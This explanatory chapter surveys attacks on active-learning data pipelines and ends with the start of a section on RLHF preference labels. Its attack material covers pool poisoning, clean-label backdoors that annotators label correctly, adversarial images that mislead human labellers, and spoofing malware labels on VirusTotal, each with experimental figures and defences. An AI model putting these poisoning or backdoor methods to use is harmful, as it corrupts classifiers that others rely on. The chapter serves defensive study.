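Payment schemes are designed to make honesty more profitable than lying. Suppose an annotator earns 0.10 for each of 1,000 labels, and the requester checks 20 labels at random and withholds the whole fee of 100 if any is wrong. An annotator who guesses on 200 hard questions gets about 100 wrong and has roughly an 88% chance of losing the fee, so guessing isn't worth the effort it saves.

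But an annotator who accepts a seller's offer of 5 for each of 20 false labels gains 100 for certain and has a 33% chance of losing 100. The rule doesn't deter him, yet the honest annotator with a 5% error rate would lose her fee 64% of the time. A more lenient rule would be fairer to her but would deter him even less. The requester can't solve this by adjusting the fee alone, because the bribe depends on what the false labels are worth to the seller.

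If nobody knows the right answers, the requester can pay annotators for matching one another, which is the simplest form of peer prediction. But on a disputed review, A matches one of the other four annotators if she tells the truth and three if she joins the colluders, so lying triples her expected payment. The guarantee that Steinhardt and colleagues proved extends to peer prediction, including students who grade one another, but it requires the teacher to grade some of the work.

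## Data planted so that the learner will ask about it

An attacker can manipulate an active learner without influencing its annotators by adding crafted examples to the pool. The query strategy sends these examples to the expert because they look informative. Even if the expert labels every one correctly, the classifier can end up less accurate or partly under the attacker's control. Votes, gold questions and payment schemes don't protect against this attack because they only address whether annotators give the right labels.

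A pool that contains crafted examples is a poisoned pool. Many systems let the public add to the pool. A spam filter, for example, learns from incoming mail, and an advertising filter learns from the advertisements that customers upload. A planted example has no effect unless the learner asks about it, but if the learner does ask, the example has much more influence than it would in passive learning. Fifty planted pictures make up 0.5% of a pool of 10,000, but if the learner asks about all of them and gets 1,000 labels in total, they make up 5% of the training data. *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025) lists small training sets and repeated rounds of training among the features that make active learning vulnerable.

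### What the attacker may want

An attacker's simplest aim is to waste the label budget. Suppose a team can pay for 100 labels, and an attacker adds 100 near-copies of one ambiguous photograph. The model's uncertainty is about the same for every copy, so a learner that picks its whole batch by uncertainty may use all 100 labels on the copies and learn little more than it would have from one.

An attacker may also want to shift the decision boundary, which is possible even when all labels are correct. Take again the disease that shows up as blood values between 0.3 and 0.8, and a learner that can only set a threshold and call everybody above it sick. Among 100 patients spread evenly, a threshold of 0.3 contradicts the labels of the 20 healthy patients above 0.8, while calling everybody healthy contradicts 50 labels. The attacker plants 31 more patients above 0.8, and the expert correctly labels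 them healthy. The threshold of 0.3 then contradicts 51 labels, so a learner that minimises contradictions calls everybody healthy, and its error on genuine patients rises from 20% to 50%. The attacker would have to add about 3,100 such patients to a pool of 10,000 if the learner chose patients for labelling at random, but only 31 if its query strategy picked every planted patient along with 100 genuine ones.

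The third aim is a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the trained model give the attacker's chosen label whenever the pattern appears. *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) gives the example of a filter for offensive advertisements. The attacker uploads harmless advertisements that carry a faint pattern, and annotators correctly mark them as acceptable. Once the filter associates the pattern with acceptable advertisements, the attacker adds it to racist ones to get them accepted. The filter still works normally on everyone else's advertisements, so its owner has little reason to suspect an attack.

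### How a correct label can teach the wrong lesson

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker crafts the inputs and leaves the labels alone, so each planted example gets the label that a competent, honest person would give it. But the learner also applies that label to other inputs that share the features the attacker chose.

Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, describe an old attack on spam filters in which the attacker fills spam messages with words that are common in ordinary mail. The messages are correctly labeled as spam, but the filter learns from them that ordinary words are a sign of spam, and it starts to block genuine mail. These messages did serious damage when they made up as little as 5% of the training data.

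Most remedies for wrong labels don't apply here. Every planted example is labeled correctly (η(x) = 0 in the notation of the noise models), so a second opinion or a panel of 15 experts would only confirm the label. Guarantees like the one for A² don't apply either, because they assume the pool comes from the same distribution as the inputs the classifier will later face.

### Examples placed on the boundary

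In the first experiments, attackers tried to lower a classifier's accuracy. In *Adversarial Active Learning* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2014), the attacker adds one example near the current decision boundary in each round, where uncertainty sampling will select it. Miller, Hu and colleagues objected that this attacker knows the true distribution of inputs and labels, which no learner knows, and that the attack seems to succeed only if the expert mislabels the planted examples. They set out to test whether it works when the expert labels consistently.

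Their learner was a linear support vector machine. In the first experiment, it had to separate two overlapping clouds of points, starting from ten labels and a pool of 190 examples. Before each query, the attacker added one point on the current boundary, choosing the point whose label would be least useful to the learner. The expert labelled every point according to the best possible boundary. With pure uncertainty sampling, the learner picked the planted points and its boundary tilted away from the best one. Averaged over ten trials, the damage lasted for about the first 15 queries. After that, the boundary was nearly right, and further planted points may have helped refine it. The attack therefore only delayed learning, but Miller, Hu and colleagues expect that wrong labels would have made the damage last.

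In the second experiment, the learner had to tell handwritten fives from sixes, using 784 pixels instead of two coordinates. The delay was much longer this time. The attack turned uncertainty sampling from the best strategy tested into the worst.

The digit experiment is less clearly a case of correct labels. Some of the planted images were a five and a six superimposed, much like the hybrid characters that Lang and Baum's annotators couldn't read. Another support vector machine, trained on the whole dataset, supplied the labels. Miller, Hu and colleagues point out that a human expert might have refused to label these images. A refusal would keep the image out of the training set, but the learner would still have used up a query.

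### Images that look the same to the learner

A more damaging attack exploits a common shortcut. Teams with few labels often use a large network that someone else trained to turn each image into a list of features, then train only a small classifier on those features. Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, assumed an attacker who knows which public network the team uses but doesn't know the classifier or the query strategy, and can't change any labels.

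The attacker plants images that look normal to a person but that the network turns into almost identical features. The small classifier therefore receives nearly the same input for a planted dog and a planted ship, but the expert correctly gives them different labels. These contradictory labels keep the classifier's uncertainty high for such images, so the learner keeps selecting them for labeling.

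In each test the learner started with 20 clean labels and requested 500 more from a pool with 500 planted examples. It used entropy sampling and a classifier with one or two layers.

| Data | Layers | Planted examples the learner chose | Expected with random choice | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 photographs | 1 | 100% | 12.6% | 86% | 35% |
| STL-10 photographs | 2 | 86% | 12.6% | 84% | 70% |
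| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1 | 100% | 1.3% | 43% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2 | 83% | 1.3% | 43% | 34% |
| Spoken commands | 1 | 100% | 1.6% | 25% | 14% |
| Spoken commands | 2 | 99.8% | 1.6% | 26% | 14% |

In the best-known result, shown in the first row, the learner chose all 500 planted photographs, although genuine ones outnumbered them eight to one, and its accuracy fell by 51 points. With the second layer, the loss on the same photographs was only 14 points.

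Most of this damage probably comes from wasting the label budget. In the first row, the learner spent all 500 labels on images that it couldn't tell apart, so it had only its 20 original labels to learn from. In the second row, it chose 430 planted photographs, which left 70 labels for genuine ones, or 90 with the original 20. On the spoken commands, the second layer didn't stop the learner from choosing nearly all the planted examples, and it didn't protect accuracy either. Müller and Böttinger don't compare these results with a classifier trained on the 20 clean labels alone. That comparison would show whether the planted images did any harm beyond using up the budget.

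### Backdoors that annotators label correctly

For a backdoor attack to work, the query strategy has to select the planted data, which then has to get past the annotator and change the model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues studied all three steps with an outside attacker, who can submit unlabelled images and use the target classifier as a customer would but can't see its internals. In one version, the attacker sees the classifier's confidence in each category and knows the query strategy. In a harder version, the attacker sees only the label the classifier gives.

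Attack success is the share of pattern-carrying inputs that the classifier puts in the attacker's chosen category. On ImageNet it exceeded 90% in some tests, although the planted images made up less than 0.1% of the training data. In the harder version, it averaged 68% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), both smaller datasets. Accuracy on ordinary images didn't fall.

In June 2020 they tested their planted images on paid workers through Amazon's SageMaker labelling service. They attacked their own classifier to avoid harming anyone else's system. They submitted two sets of 500 photographs, each with 105 planted images and 395 clean ones, and three workers labelled every photograph. All the planted images met the service's default condition for sending an image to people. The workers gave 98.1% of the planted images the label the attacker wanted, and they labelled 99.1%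 of the clean images correctly.

The attacker wanted the workers to label the planted images correctly, so that a Rottweiler with a faint pattern on it, for example, would get the label "Rottweiler". The workers gave none of the planted images a wrong label, and they chose "unsure" for the 1.9% that didn't get the desired label. In a different kind of attack, the crafted input leads the annotator to give a wrong label. The SageMaker test covered only selection and labelling, and the evidence that such images implant a backdoor comes from the laboratory experiments.

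### How much the query strategy contributes

An attacker could also poison the data for passive learning. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an attack called ALA to measure how much easier active learning makes the attacker's job. The attacker has a copy of the model just before it starts choosing from a new pool. He alters a few images in the pool so that they carry the pattern and the model is very unsure of them. The learner then requests labels for 10% of the pool over ten rounds.

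On CIFAR-10, when planted images made up 0.5% of the pool, entropy sampling selected 89% of them and random selection picked 9%. In a pool of 10,000, that is about 45 of the 50 planted images, compared with four for random selection. Nearly all of the 45 were selected in the first round of 100 queries, so almost half of that batch was poisoned.

The headline figure for ALA is an attack success of up to 94%. It comes from SVHN, where the backdoor works almost as well without any help from the query strategy. These are the results for the more effective of two patterns, with 1% of the pool poisoned:

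| Dataset | Random selection | Margin | Entropy | Least confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 84% | 91% | 94% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 38% | 48% | 52% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 22% | 27% | 34% | 35% |

Uncertainty sampling helps the attacker most clearly on CIFAR-10, where it more than doubles the attack's success rate. On SVHN it adds about ten percentage points. The other pattern failed on SVHN, where its success rate was 10% under every strategy, as expected by chance with ten categories.

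Zhi and colleagues describe the planted images as undetectable to human annotators, but they didn't test this. The labels came from the datasets, so no annotator saw the images. The pool was also unusual because it consisted of distorted pictures that the original model had misclassified.

Mendez also found that the attack's success depends heavily on the task. With 1% of the data poisoned, backdoors succeeded more than 95% of the time on simple data such as handwritten digits, but CIFAR-10 and a larger type of network were harder to attack. Poisoning worked better when the attacker altered examples after the learner had chosen them, though Mendez notes that real attackers seldom get that chance.

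### Which attackers are realistic

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What he must know or have | Who labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, Hu and colleagues | One new example in the pool per query | The labelled data, the pool and the current boundary | A fixed rule or a second classifier | Delayed learning, longer with digits |
| Müller and Böttinger | 500 examples in the pool | The public network that extracts the features | The datasets' own labels | Accuracy down by 9 to 51 points |
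| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | Images submitted for retraining | Up to about 520,000 replies from the target classifier | Datasets in the laboratory, paid workers on SageMaker | 98.1% of planted images labelled as desired |
| Zhi and colleagues | 0.5% or 1% of a new pool | A complete copy of the model | The datasets' own labels | Attack success of up to 94% |

All four attackers can add or alter unlabelled examples, which is easy if the pool comes from the public and hard if it is a hospital's own archive. They differ more in what they need to know.

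ALA requires the most knowledge of the target model. Miller, Hu and colleagues argue that an attacker will know a classifier completely only if it is public or he is an insider. Zhi and colleagues also tested ALA with a substitute for the target model. The planted images then did no better than under random selection, even when the substitute differed only in its random starting values. The images that produce the most uncertain predictions vary a good deal between models, so the attacker can't rely on a guess about the target. But a team that fine-tunes a published model and then publishes the result would give him the knowledge he needs.

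The attacker that Miller, Hu and colleagues assume isn't very realistic either. They criticise the 2014 attack for assuming that the attacker knows the classifier after every round, since learning this could take a great many probes between rounds, but they make the same assumption themselves.

The outsider in Double-Cross needs only permission to use the classifier. But he may need to use it about 520,000 times, which would take six days at one image per second. A service that limits or monitors how much customers use it would have a good chance of noticing. Stopping earlier didn't necessarily weaken the backdoor, but it tended to make the pattern more visible.

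Müller and Böttinger's attack is the easiest to carry out and makes the most realistic assumptions about what the attacker knows, because teams often use well-known public networks and the attacker can prepare everything on his own computer. Double-Cross has the best evidence overall, because it is the only one of the four attacks that its designers tested on human annotators and a commercial labelling service. In all of these experiments, the researchers attacked systems they had set up themselves, so the results show that such attacks are possible but provide little evidence of how often they happen.

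### Mixing in other queries

The most direct defence is to make the query strategy harder to exploit. Miller, Hu and colleagues had their learner choose each query by uncertainty with probability 1 − p, and by how useful it expected the label to be with probability p. Under attack, accuracy improved steadily as p rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Without an attack, p had little effect on accuracy.

The mixtures withstood the attack mostly because the learner queried fewer planted points. After 15 queries chosen purely by uncertainty, 15 of the learner's 25 training labels belong to planted points. With p = 0.75, the uncertainty rule chooses only about four of the 15 queries, so the planted share drops from 60% to about 16%, provided that the other rule avoids planted points. The other rule was almost certain to avoid them in this experiment because the attacker planted the points with the lowest expected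 usefulness. An attacker who knew about the mixture could plant different ones. Purely random queries also withstood the attack, and an attacker can't exploit them in this way, but they gave a less accurate classifier than the mixtures.

Mixing in random queries is less promising against backdoors. The ALA experiment on CIFAR-10 used 50 planted images and 1,000 queries. If half of the queries were random, 500 would still go to the images with the highest entropy, which is enough to collect every planted one. Mixing might still help a little if, as Zhi and colleagues think, the model becomes less uncertain about planted images once the first round has changed it. But on SVHN, even a learner that chose every query at random ended up with a backdoor that worked 84% of the time.

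Zhi and colleagues suggest randomising or combining several query strategies, but they haven't tested this. Their results give some reason to think it could help, since margin sampling selected only 36% of the planted CIFAR-10 images, while entropy sampling selected 89%. This is probably because the attacker had designed the images to have high entropy. An image can have high entropy without a near-tie between its two most likely labels, like photograph B in the cat, dog and fox example. Switching permanently to margin sampling wouldn't help for long, though, because the attacker could design images that it would select.

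### Filtering out unusual examples

Planted examples are often statistically odd, so a team could remove the oddest examples from the pool before the learner selects from it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the purpose of active learning. A classifier benefits mainly from new labels for inputs unlike those it was trained on, and an anomaly filter removes those inputs.

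Suppose a pool of 10,000 scans contains 50 planted ones and 30 that show a rare disease. A filter that discards the 500 oddest scans might remove 45 of the planted ones. But if it also removed the 30 scans showing the disease, the classifier would never learn to recognise that disease. Miller, Hu and colleagues likewise keep some uncertainty sampling in their mixture because it is good at discovering categories that nobody knew were in the pool.

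The conflict is less severe if the filter looks for signs of manipulation instead of novelty in general. In Müller and Böttinger's attack, 500 images of different things have practically the same features. Scans of a new disease might resemble one another, but an expert wouldn't label them as ten different things. A team that searched for groups of near-identical features with contradictory labels could probably detect this attack with little effort, but only after paying for some of the labels. It would have more trouble detecting a faint pattern on otherwise normal pictures.

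The 2019 review of defences by Miller and colleagues gives two reasons for cautious optimism about filters. A stronger attack is often easier to detect, so the attacker can't simply plant more or stranger examples. The attacker is also less likely to know the details of the filter than those of the classifier. To detect attacks that lower accuracy, the review describes checking whether training on the new examples makes the classifier worse on clean validation data. This would catch a shifted boundary, but not a well-made backdoor. In the ALA experiments, accuracy on clean images was about the same with and without the planted images.

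Annotators don't reliably filter out backdoors. Workers on SageMaker could answer "unsure" but did so for only four of the 210 planted images. Nobody had warned them to look for patterns, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues doubt that a warning would help much, because the attacker can change what the pattern looks like.

### Limiting each source

If a team records where its examples come from, it can limit how many examples from any one contributor it queries. None of these experiments tested such a limit, but they give some idea of how many examples an attacker needs. In one Double-Cross test on ImageNet, 512 planted images gave a fairly high success rate. With a limit of ten images per account, the attacker would need 52 accounts, which is inconvenient but possible on a platform where accounts are free.

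The limit would have to apply across all rounds of retraining. In the same test, the attack worked better with 256 planted images in each of two rounds than with 512 in a single round, so a limit that resets every round would not stop an attacker who spreads the images over several rounds.

Limiting the number of examples per source makes an attack harder but doesn't guarantee safety. Even a limit of one may be too high for simple models. *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proved that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear classifiers and small two-layer networks. The proof doesn't extend to the large networks in the other experiments.

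Records of origin can also identify a part of the data that is certainly clean. A team could keep that part for testing and, if it found a backdoor, remove everything from the same source as the planted examples.

### Robust training

A final defence is to make the model less sensitive to planted examples after the learner has selected them. Adversarially robust training, which penalises a model if small changes to an input alter its answer, should make it harder for a faint pattern to control the model's answers. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, where their attack otherwise succeeded 68% of the time on average. Success fell to 15.5%, or 23.2% with a stronger pattern, but accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 95% to 90%. For ImageNet, the published robust model lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy, which few users would accept.

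Retraining the borrowed network together with the small classifier defends against Müller and Böttinger's attack. The network learns to tell the planted images apart, which cancelled the attack completely in their experiments. But retraining a network with more than 25 million weights takes far more labels than a team has at the start of active learning, and with only a few hundred the network is likely to overfit. By the time the team has enough labels, the attacker may already have wasted much of the budget.

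A team can also inspect the finished model for backdoors, using some methods that don't need the poisoned training data. These methods were mostly designed for attackers who train a model themselves and then give it to others. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues think the methods might also work against Double-Cross, but that its faint patterns could be harder to find.

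## Data crafted so that the expert labels it wrongly

The workers in the Double-Cross test gave the planted images the labels any competent person would have chosen. An attacker can also try to craft an example that leads an honest, careful expert to give a wrong label. Asking the expert again helps little, since she will see the same thing, and a panel of honest experts may all mislabel the example.

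### Queries that nobody could answer

Something similar can happen without an attacker. In 1992, Lang and Baum's learner composed its own handwritten characters, and many were unreadable hybrids because of how it searched. Baum and Lang's *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* (1990) describes this search, in which the learner takes a positive and a negative example and bisects the line between them, starting at the halfway point.

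When a computer program answered the questions, the method reached 99% accuracy on two artificial problems in an hour and a half, while standard training still fitted only 90% of the data after 150 hours. With images, however, the point halfway between two examples is both of them superimposed, each at half strength. After five answers, the learner has narrowed its search to 1/32 of the line between an image of a 5 and an image of a 7, and every image in that stretch is nearly the same blend.

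*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical query as a blur between a 5 and a 7, to which people gave very inconsistent answers. It adds that psychologists find this normal, because people are seldom consistent about exactly where a category ends. According to *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis*, annotators still struggle to interpret images that learners generate with modern neural networks.

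Choosing from a pool avoids most of this. Whoever wrote a digit on an envelope meant a five or a seven, so a right answer exists even if the handwriting is poor, and few people write digits halfway between the two. But choosing from a pool can require many more labels. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) gives an example that amounts to 1,000 points around a circle, with a straight line separating exactly one from the rest. A learner that can ask only about those points may have to try nearly all of them. If it can ask about any location, it can search for the line itself, and the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. However, the analysis assumes that every answer is right, which was not true for Lang and Baum.

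Angluin and colleagues suggest letting the expert answer "I don't know" and allowing the finished classifier to give such items any label. If nobody can say what a blur is, they reason, its label doesn't matter. That makes sense when the learner generated the blur, since nobody will ever submit one, but less sense when an attacker added the image to the pool, because the attacker may well submit more like it. The superimposed fives and sixes that Miller, Hu and colleagues planted show how easily an attacker can bring such hybrids back. Still, an attacker would gain more from an image that the expert confidently mislabels than from one that the expert can't identify.

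### A nudge, a mistake or a changed picture

Most of the evidence on whether crafted images can deceive people comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered, usually slightly, to make a classifier get them wrong. Three different effects on people are easy to confuse:

- A nudge: people who must choose between given options pick the attacker's option somewhat more often than they otherwise would.
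- A mistake at leisure: somebody with plenty of time gives a wrong label to an image that still shows what it showed before.
- A changed picture: the alteration has turned the image into a picture of something else, and people report what they now see.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that altered photographs could nudge people's choices when they labeled images quickly. They altered the photographs to make a group of ten classifiers mistake one category for another, such as a cat for a dog or a spider for a snake. Pixel values changed by up to 32 steps on a scale of 255, which is enough to notice on a screen. Each of 38 participants saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise, and then chose between two categories.

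As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the alteration upside down before adding it to the picture. The upside-down version degrades the image about as much but hardly affects classifiers. Each participant judged up to three groups of pictures (pets, vegetables, and spiders and snakes), giving 91 combinations of participant and group. Accuracy on the altered pictures was lower than on the originals in 69 of the 91, and lower than on the control pictures in 61. If the alteration had no effect, each count would be expected to be about 45.

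In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They picked the attacker's option significantly more than half the time in all three groups, but the bias was significant only when they answered fairly quickly.

This evidence doesn't show that an annotator would give a wrong label without time pressure. Elsayed and colleagues deliberately kept the alterations small enough that an unhurried person would still see the original object, and they report that typical pictures from the experiment didn't fool people who had unlimited time.

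Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested longer viewing times and smaller alterations in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They found that alterations that fool networks still bias people's choices in the same direction. In a talk on the results, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, one of the researchers put the bias at 2 to 3% for an alteration of size 2, a sixteenth of the size Elsayed and colleagues used. The bias grew with the size of the alteration.

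A lean of 2 or 3 percentage points would change hardly any labels on a clear photograph of a cat. It could matter for images that divide people evenly, which uncertainty sampling is somewhat more likely to select. If each person picks the attacker's option 52.5% of the time instead of 50%, the attacker gains about 25 labels in 1,000. Voting makes this worse, because a majority of 15 independent voters would pick that option about 58% of the time.

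### Guessing what the machine saw

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) claim a closer match between people and machines. They showed 200 people 48 abstract patterns that the network AlexNet had classified as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Each pattern came with two labels, AlexNet's and one picked at random from the other patterns' labels, and people had to say which was the machine's. They chose correctly 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. When participants had to answer "What is this?" from a list of all 48 labels, 90% of them agreed with AlexNet more often than chance, although chance is only about 2% in that task.

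These are not labelling mistakes, because an abstract pattern has no correct label and people were guessing a machine's answer rather than giving their own. Zhou and Firestone also tested handwritten digits altered to fool a network, but didn't let people choose the original digit. The researchers who made those digits had found that people chose the original when they could.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) disputes how much people and neural networks agree on labels for adversarial images. It reports that agreement was weak, varied a lot between people and images, and fell nearly to chance in experiments that controlled the choice of images and labels. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, as when people choose "bagel" for an orange blob because most other labels on the list fit worse.

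People who have to label a meaningless image don't choose at random, so an annotation form without a "none of these" option gives an attacker some influence over the labels of images that should get no label.

### Small changes that alter what an image shows

The strongest evidence that people give wrong labels even without time pressure comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, changing no pixel by more than eight steps out of 255. A classifier they had trained to resist such changes still got 2,629 wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, then tried to label those photographs.

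Bartoldson and colleagues report that the three people labelled about 64% of the altered photographs correctly, and GPT-4 44%. The people's accuracy was on average 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. The researchers counted an altered photograph as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. They called the other 727 invalid. In 39% of these, or about 280, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the classifier, and the picture clearly showed the wrong kind of thing. The rest of the invalid photographs showed nothing recognisable.

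These 280 pictures are only 2.8% of the test set, but an attacker can choose which pictures to plant. If he needs 50 deceptive ones, he can alter 10,000, show them to a few people and keep the ones that fool them. However, the experiment had only three human participants, all of whom worked on the project, and CIFAR-10 photographs are just 32 pixels across, which leaves little detail to check.

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found that small changes to high-resolution images can also fool people, and do so more easily if the attacker works against a network trained to resist attacks. This is a problem for robust training as a defence against backdoors, because the better a network resists faint patterns, the more useful it may be for designing pictures that deceive the annotators.

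Such a network is still an imperfect guide to human vision. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested the match using 1,008 images, with about 11 human judgements per image. The 64 participants worked at their own pace and rated each answer as certain, hesitant or a guess. The paper concluded that a network can resist adversarial images without categorizing images as people do, so an attacker would still need to test images on people.

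Whether a label for an altered picture is wrong depends on what the label describes. If it describes what the picture shows, and a photograph of a cat now looks like a dog to everyone, "dog" is a reasonable label, and the picture belongs with planted data that experts label correctly. If it describes something outside the picture, such as whether a patient has a tumour, a label that matches a misleadingly altered scan is false, however convincing the scan is.

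It is hard to show that people with no time limit have mislabeled an ordinary photograph, because what unhurried people see is usually the standard for the correct label. If they all see a dog, there is little ground for saying that the image still shows a cat. Elsayed and colleagues point out that research on fooling people without a time limit needs a better standard of truth than human labels.

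Changed pictures are therefore the main danger for an annotation job, at least when the labels describe something beyond the image, such as a patient or a product. Nudges matter only for doubtful images. Genuine mistakes made without time pressure would corrupt any job, but the experiments give little evidence of them beyond cases better described as changed pictures or as guesses about unrecognisable ones.

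### When the annotator is a program

Attackers can also deceive automated annotators. People who train programs to detect malicious Android apps often take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans each uploaded file with more than 70 antivirus engines. They count an app as malicious if enough engines flag it. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) altered harmless apps to include an inert trace of known malware, an attack they call label spoofing. The engines correctly detected the trace, but the apps still did nothing harmful.

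They uploaded 160 altered apps. At least one engine flagged each app, and the average was 13 of the 62 available engines. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 apps they had taken apart and reassembled without adding the trace, and no engine flagged any of them.

The 13 engines were all reacting to the same trace, so their agreement was probably only slightly stronger evidence than a detection by one engine. Lan and colleagues cite earlier research in which false alarms became much rarer once more than five engines agreed, but that finding concerns accidental errors.

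Lan and colleagues simulated the next step to avoid polluting public data. They trained detectors on about 33,000 apps, half of them malicious, and relabelled some of the harmless ones as malware. The table gives the share of real malware that each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag only 0.1% of harmless apps. Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan are ways of turning an app into features.

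| Detector | No spoofed apps | 1% spoofed | 5% spoofed | 20% spoofed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, support vector machine | 60% | 57% | 48% | 23% |
| Drebin, boosted decision trees | 85% | 84% | 78% | 72% |
| Drebin, neural network | 55% | 43% | 15% | 8% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60% | 56% | 53% | 41% |
| MalScan, random forest | 68% | 66% | 67% | 56% |

False labels on harmless apps make the detectors miss malware because the detectors learn to give harmless apps in general higher malware scores. To keep false alarms at 0.1%, the operator has to raise the threshold, and more malware then falls below it.

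Lan and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that 1% spoofed apps is enough to put detectors out of service. At 1%, four of the five detectors lost less than four percentage points. The neural network lost about 12, but its results had a standard deviation of 13.5 points between runs. With a looser limit of 1% false alarms, no detector lost more than two points. The neural network did become poor with 5% spoofed apps and nearly useless with 20%.

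The attack on a single chosen app is more worrying. Lan and colleagues added just five variants of TikTok, labelled as malware, which made up 0.015% of the training data. When false alarms were limited to 1%, four of the five detectors classified the real TikTok as malware in every run, and the neural network did so in 80%. The detectors' ability to detect other malware hardly changed, so an overall accuracy test would probably miss the attack. With the stricter limit of 0.1%, the two random forests still misclassified TikTok in 80% and 90% of runs, but the support vector machine never did, even with 1,000 variants. These results all come from simulated variants of one app.

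None of these detectors was trained with active learning. An active learner that queried the five variants would give them more weight, as it does with other planted data. Lan and colleagues also cite McFadden and colleagues (2024), who reduced an Android malware detector's overall performance by flipping labels during active learning.

### Giving the expert a better look

The obvious remedy for nudges is more viewing time, which most annotators already have. Five seconds is at least 70 times as long as participants in the 2018 experiment saw each picture. But extra time won't help an annotator find the original cat in a picture that now shows a dog, or read a hybrid character.

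When an image is unreadable, giving the expert a way to decline is more useful than giving her more time. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) gave participants no time limit and placed a "Cannot tell" button beside the ten category labels, because otherwise a lucky guess would count as recognition. In an annotation job with ten categories, random guesses would be wrong 90% of the time, and the learner couldn't distinguish them from considered answers. Theory also supports allowing refusals, since Angluin and colleagues found a learning problem in which wrong answers make a learner ask far more questions than the same number of refusals would. However, the button doesn't help with deceptive images, because the expert believes she recognises them.

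A second view in another format helps if the deception depends on the details of one file. In the 2018 experiment, the altered pictures fooled two classifiers that hadn't been used to design them between 57% and 89% of the time. Turning the alteration upside down changed the classifiers' predictions on fewer than 1.5% of images, so the match between alteration and picture matters a great deal. But cropping or rotating a file doesn't reliably remove the deception. Elsayed and colleagues mention attacks on classifiers that survived being photographed or viewed from other angles, and the 2023 experiments used alterations designed to withstand geometric changes. A new photograph of the same object, or a second scan of the same patient, is much better because the attacker hasn't altered it.

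For software, the equivalent is to run the app and watch what it does instead of searching its files for known traces. Testing the app with antivirus products in a different setting can also reveal disagreement that a single panel of engines doesn't show. Three of nine antivirus products on simulated phones flagged one altered app, although the same companies' engines on VirusTotal had not.

Comparing a label with the labels of similar examples takes less work, but it's a poor substitute. Lan and colleagues added 100 TikTok variants and then tried a filter that does this. With the 1% limit on false alarms, the attack still succeeded in at least 90% of runs against every detector. The variants resembled one another and all had the same false label, so each made the others look correct. The relabelling method of Forhad and Shi, which looks for labels that conflict with those of neighbouring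 examples, could fail in the same way. Even without an attack, one version of Lan and colleagues' filter cut the share of malware that the MaMaDroid detector caught from 59% to 12% under the stricter limit.

The most reliable check is evidence that the attacker didn't supply. Altering an app invalidates its developer's digital signature, so Lan and colleagues suggest that antivirus companies could keep lists of signatures from legitimate developers. This would cover only some apps. A hospital could compare a suspicious scan with a blood test or a biopsy. In the theory of Angluin and colleagues, too, the learners that withstand wrong answers about single examples have a second source of information, which is always right and identifies errors in the whole classifier.

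Such evidence is usually expensive, so a team has to choose where to use it. Suppose a second scan costs 20 times as much as a label. Repeating the scan for all of 1,000 queries would cost as much as 20,000 labels, but if only 60 of the queries came from outside the hospital, checking those would cost as much as 1,200. Picking them out again requires a record of where each example came from. The check also requires that a second source can settle the correct label, which may not be possible when the expert is judging a persuasive answer from a language model.

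## Human judgements of language-model answers

A biopsy can show whether an expert labelled a scan correctly, but usually no test can show which of two answers from a language model is better. Developers instead ask an annotator to read a prompt and two answers and pick the answer she prefers. Her choice is called a preference label. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which can score any answer. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

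### From choices to scores

Reward models usually rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers a and b have scores R(a) and R(b), the probability that an annotator prefers a is

p = σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores 2.2 higher than the other wins 90% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

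Now suppose that annotators record the opposite of their preference with probability η. Answer a gets the label if an annotator prefers it and records her choice correctly, or if she prefers b and slips. That happens with probability

(1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = (1 − 2η)p + η.

With p = 0.9 and η = 0.2, the observed rate is 0.74, and the fitted score gap is about 1.05 instead of 2.2. *ROPO* (2024) proves that the same formula applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model.

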